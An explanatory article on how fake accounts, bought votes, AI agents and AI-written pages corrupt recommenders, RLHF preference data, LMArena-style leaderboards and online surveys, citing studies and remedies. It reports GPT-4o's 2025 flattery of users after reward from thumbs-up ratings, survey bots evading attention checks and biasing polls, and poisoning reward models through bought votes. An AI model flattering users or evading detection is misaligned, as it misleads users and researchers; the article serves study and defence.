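*IndirectAD* (2025) tested this kind of manipulation on four public datasets and three recommender models. Fake profiles equal to 0.05% of users were enough to make the models show a chosen item more often. That would be 500 accounts on a service with a million users. The profiles linked the promoted item to its intended audience through another item, which required fewer fake profiles than promoting it directly.

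The datasets were fixed records, so the experiment couldn't show how real users would react to the promoted item. If they skipped it, a live service would soon stop recommending it. If they liked it, its new position would bring genuine clicks, which would remain in the data after the service deleted the fake accounts. To undo the manipulation, the service would also have to discount the clicks caused by its own recommendations.

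Payment rules offer little protection here, because the faker wants an audience rather than royalties. At $2.67 for a place on a family plan, 500 accounts would cost about $1,300 a month, which might be a modest promotion budget for a record label.

Early defences looked for fake profiles that resembled one another, as in a well-known method that Bhaskar Mehta and colleagues published in 2007. This works on fakes that a script produces from one template, but AI agents could give each account a different and plausible history. Services can also limit how much a new account influences other people's recommendations, but they then learn more slowly from real newcomers.

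Honest agents can mislead a recommender too. An agent that opens forty pages to buy one monitor makes its owner look more interested in monitors than they are. Across many owners, the recommender would also learn what is easy for agents to click. In the Austrian newspaper experiment, that depended on the page's code.

### Votes that choose what models read

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on a collection of web pages called WebText. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, OpenAI kept those linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit counts the author's own vote automatically, so two more upvotes were enough. Few people at the time would have faked votes to influence a language model, but plenty wanted traffic from Reddit.

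For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText and other selected sources, then used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web. Votes on some pages therefore affected whether the model was trained on pages that nobody had voted on.

Developers have also used votes to train models on which answers to give. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. It counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another comment and still has a higher score. If a comment from noon has 30 points and one from three o'clock has 20, the dataset records no preference, because the older comment had longer to collect votes. If someone buys 11 votes for the newer comment, bringing it to 31 points, the dataset records a preference created by the bought votes.

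Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A false preference affects more than one answer because the reward model learns to give higher scores to any answer that shares features with the preferred ones.

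Newer published pipelines rely less on votes. For FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model grade about half a million web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to grade the rest by the same standard. DataComp-LM, another open project from 2024, trained its classifier partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Votes still influence that classifier, but faking a few would hardly change it because it learns from many thousands of posts. Large AI companies rarely publish their filters, so it is unclear how much they rely on votes.

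### Ratings in chat products and on leaderboards

Chatbot makers also collect votes from their own users. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Real people gave those ratings, so a developer can go wrong even when the votes are genuine. Later that year, Hilel, Shenfeld, Andreas and Choshen showed that a single user's prompts and ratings could lastingly change what a model asserts if its developer trained on them.

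Public leaderboards offer more obvious rewards. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score such that

chance that A beats B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A's score is 0.2 higher, A should win about 55% of their contests. Because the scores are relative, a vote between two other chatbots can also change A's rank. A's rival drops, for instance, when it loses to a weak model.

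Someone rigging votes on Chatbot Arena needs far fewer of them if they also vote in contests that don't include the model they want to promote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that the site has more than 190 models and that only about 1% of new contests involve any particular one. Using 1.7 million past votes, it found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank if the voter also used the other 99%. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that altering a simulated leaderboard would take about a thousand votes. Its method identified which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, so hiding the models' names gave little protection.

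Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several strategies for raising a model's rank, using more than 100,000 real LMArena votes covering 55 models. Strategic voting raised some models by up to 20 places with up to 10,000 added votes. A rise of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 added votes. Some models also rose when the researchers added copies of other models, or added contests in a language that the favoured model handled well. Together, the strategies could raise a model by up to 45 places. Prompts chosen this way would also bias any later test that reused them.

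In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the fewest votes they could reverse or add, up to 5% of the total, to replace the top-ranked competitor.

| Ranking | Recorded results | Results reversed to change first place | Results added to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena sample | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
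| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 10,501 | 12 | Not possible within 5% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 25 | Not possible within 5% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 46 | Not possible within 5% |
| Top 50 NBA basketball teams | 109,892 | 15 | 55 |

The basketball row shows that the method makes a ranking fragile whenever its leaders are close, even if nobody is cheating. A faker would also find it much harder to change the leader with nine votes than the table suggests, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues knew every recorded vote and could choose the contests, while visitors to LMArena are given random pairs. When they required the new leader's advantage to exceed the statistical uncertainty, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. A leaderboard could therefore remove much of the incentive for small manipulations by showing close models as tied.

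*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work with LMArena to add defences to the site's existing Cloudflare bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. One defence compares each user's votes with earlier users' votes on the same pairs, which can expose someone who votes at random after enough votes. According to the paper, such measures can't completely prevent manipulation but can make it much more expensive.

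Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote would be a weak obstacle, adding at most about $4 to the cost of a thousand votes at the prices human solvers charge. An agent session for each vote would bring the total to between $16 and $139. Fleisig and colleagues note that these rankings affect funding and revenue, so a developer can gain far more than that from a better rank. Limiting each person to a few votes would be a stronger obstacle, because the developer would then have to recruit hundreds of people.

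### Agents in surveys and paid annotation

Companies called panels pay people to answer researchers' surveys, and AI developers similarly hire people to label data or compare answers. Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, served both groups. Amazon launched it in 2005 for small tasks that were hard for machines, and in 2018 tried to reposition it as a labelling service for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Participants earn a fee for each completed task, so anyone who can automate the work has a motive to do so and collect more fees, just as people who fake song plays do.

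*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

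The program made some mistakes that a detector could use. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers too many for a typical person, and it refused to agree with two statements in favour of chaos. But its answers were consistent with each other, which survey researchers had long treated as a sign of a careful participant. Its older characters were more likely to own their homes, and those over 65 spent no time at their children's sports events.

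Westwood also instructed the program to bias poll results. A few fake respondents can do this in a close race. If 1,000 people split evenly between two candidates, adding 42 fake respondents who all choose the same candidate produces a 52–48 lead.

### How many participants are agents

Showing that an agent can complete a survey doesn't show that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three cases: people who use a language model to help with answers, people who give an agent a link to one survey, and agents that maintain panel accounts without a human. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, while panels track each account's history and devices over many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking the result but also keeps the code from fraudsters. One of the five writers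 works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), funded by Prolific, recruited 5,200 participants from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of participants on MTurk as automated and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged participants gave poor answers, whereas AI agents given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The researchers concluded that most of the flagged participants were old-fashioned scripts.

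Prolific's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Its false-positive rate must be low, since it flagged so few of the thousands of real participants. Its miss rate is harder to estimate, because the 125 test surveys came from only five agents, one of them made by Prolific. Westwood declined to join the study and pointed out that outsiders can't test the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

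Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their tests and calibrated them on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five of the original 12 tests, choosing ones that nearly all of these people passed and many agents failed. One measured typing, and others asked for knowledge few people have or hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The table shows the share of participants who failed at least one of the five.

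| Source | Participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The share of Prolific participants flagged was not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and flagged 2.4% of honest participants everywhere, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the MTurk sample. The true shares could be lower, because the tests can also flag people who look up an answer or paste one from a chatbot, as someone alone at home may do.

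They could also be higher if some agents escaped detection. Commercial agents with simple instructions always failed the tests, as did six agents that independent experts designed without seeing the survey. One expert who knew the tests and could practise on the survey produced an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it to earn survey fees would lose money. Someone trying to sway a poll might still pay for such agents, since 42 of them would cost about $220 after subtracting the fees they earned, though they would still have to get onto the panel.

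MTurk's rate in this study was more than twice its rate in Prolific's study. The two studies used different tests and different participants, since Prolific's recruited people with high approval ratings. Both still found that MTurk was much worse than the other platforms.

Other claims have held up less well. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported signs of bots in the reaction times of 39 Prolific participants. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they later accepted another researcher's demonstration that these signs weren't sufficient evidence. Surveys that anyone can join through a public link seem more vulnerable to bots than panels are. In *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, researchers who expected about 60 responses had 32 after three weeks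 and 2,334 a week later. They suspected that AI had written most of them.

### People who ask a chatbot for the answer

Participants who paste in a chatbot's answers seem to be much more common than agents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and recorded their typing and pasting. No participant used a browsing agent, but there were signs of help from a language model in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. Xu and Malkin couldn't prove that any individual response involved a model, or tell whether a model had corrected a sentence or invented an opinion.

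*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but some answers were obviously written by a model. The paper also describes a subtler effect, in which people behave differently because they suspect that other participants, or their partner in a game, are machines.

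These answers can end up in datasets. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers to write text had noticed answers from language models. About six of the 44 kept those answers without treating them differently. A model trained on such text to learn how people write or what they value learns partly from another model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how agents affect survey results by asking participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. A survey's result can therefore depend heavily on whether the researcher removes participants who fail. The difference doesn't show that agents distorted the answers, because people who use AI to complete surveys would presumably find it more acceptable.

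Human annotators can also give misleading answers without using AI. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Removing the least consistent annotators from preference data changed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who replaced every agent with a person would therefore still have to check whether the answers reflected real opinions.

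MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), and Amazon's labelling tools lost access to its workers the same day. Amazon gave no reason in the notice.

### AI-written pages and model collapse

Language models have changed the web's text much faster than agents have changed its traffic. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, it would pass 50% in late 2029.

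The 24% estimate comes from running two AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. The detectors' error rates were estimated from texts of known origin and from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models. The 24% is a share of pages, not words, and includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised.

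AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites using PageRank, which scores a site highly if other highly scored sites link to it. The share of AI text was 11.6% in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% in the lowest-ranked, which includes many small businesses and personal pages. A developer who favoured well-linked sites would get less AI text, but also fewer pages by ordinary people.

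Developers worry about AI text partly because of a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the training data, trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. They called this degradation model collapse. Each model produces only a limited sample of text, so rare facts and phrases drop out of the next model's training data.

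Later work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models don't collapse if developers add model-generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data. For example, suppose a model has to learn the average rating people would give a film, which is 70 out of 100, and individual ratings typically differ from that by 10 points. With 100 real ratings, its estimate will typically be wrong by about 1 point. It then generates 100 ratings around its own estimate.

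- If the next model learns only from the invented ratings, it adds a new error of the same size. The errors partly cancel, but after 100 generations the estimate is typically wrong by 10 points.
- If each model learns from all the ratings so far, the second batch is half of the data, so its error counts for half. The third batch's error counts for a third, and so on. However many generations follow, the typical error stays below 1.3 points.

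The web is closer to the second case, because old pages mostly remain available when new ones appear. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, for simpler models, adding more data eventually stops helping if a fixed share of it is synthetic and poor. A developer who trains only on recent pages also loses some of the protection that old pages provide.

Fake votes push the average in one direction, whereas the invented ratings in the film example are as likely to be too high as too low. Someone promoting the film would always add a rating of 100. If one rating in ten is theirs, the average becomes 73, and collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions leaves it at 73. The model only becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Keeping real data in the mix reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

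Filtering can also spread a faker's preferences beyond the comments that received fake votes. Suppose a company buys votes for comments that praise its painkiller, and a developer trains a reward model on the scores. The reward model may learn that people like confident brand recommendations and favour them in answers about other drugs. A detector of AI text wouldn't catch this if people wrote every comment, and removing the fake votes wouldn't filter out AI-written comments that real readers upvoted.

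### Which remedies have evidence

Data from before agents and chatbots spread is the simplest protection against AI text. Visokay and colleagues could use old crawls to calibrate their detectors because those pages contained so little of it, and Gerstgrasser's result gives developers a reason to keep such data. Old data protects less well against fake votes, since people were selling Reddit votes long before 2022. It also goes out of date. A language model can still learn grammar and history from old pages, but a recommender can't use them to learn who likes a song released last week.

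Verified panels are the best-supported remedy for paid data. Prolific came out well in a study it didn't fund, and Zhang and colleagues judged that platforms with low rates of AI agents had enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many of them. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) describes Prolific's identity checks and its promise to refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. Verasight, another panel, described similar checks of phones, public records and location in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). The comparison between panels isn't a controlled experiment, because they also differ in what they pay and whom they attract.

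Better panels don't necessarily cost more. Bradley, who runs Prolific, reports that one participant who meets a high quality threshold costs $8.26 on panels that recruit directly and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' participants. These figures come from Prolific's own study, which measured attention and honesty more than whether participants were AI agents.

An identity check doesn't stop a real person from consulting a chatbot. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that any of them used it. But fewer than five of 50 had used it without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

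Giving unverified accounts less weight reduces the influence of fake accounts. Suppose a ranking receives 600 votes from verified people, 300 from honest unverified people and 100 from fake accounts. If an unverified vote counts for a quarter of a verified one, the fake accounts' share falls from 10% to 3.6%. The honest unverified voters' share also falls, from 30% to 11%, so the ranking will be less accurate if their tastes differ from everyone else's. The leaderboard studies show that a site can learn something from an account's past votes, which may be a fairer basis for its weight than identity verification.

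Provenance records, which document where each piece of data came from, make it possible to correct faked data later, though they don't prevent faking. Ghafouri and colleagues could remove inconsistent annotators only because the datasets linked each rating to the person who gave it. Zhang and colleagues had typing records, and when they excluded the flagged MTurk participants, the average rating of AI use fell from 2.33 to 1.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rating given by people tested in person. A dataset that stores only a comment's total score can't be corrected this way, because removing the fake votes requires knowing which accounts cast them.
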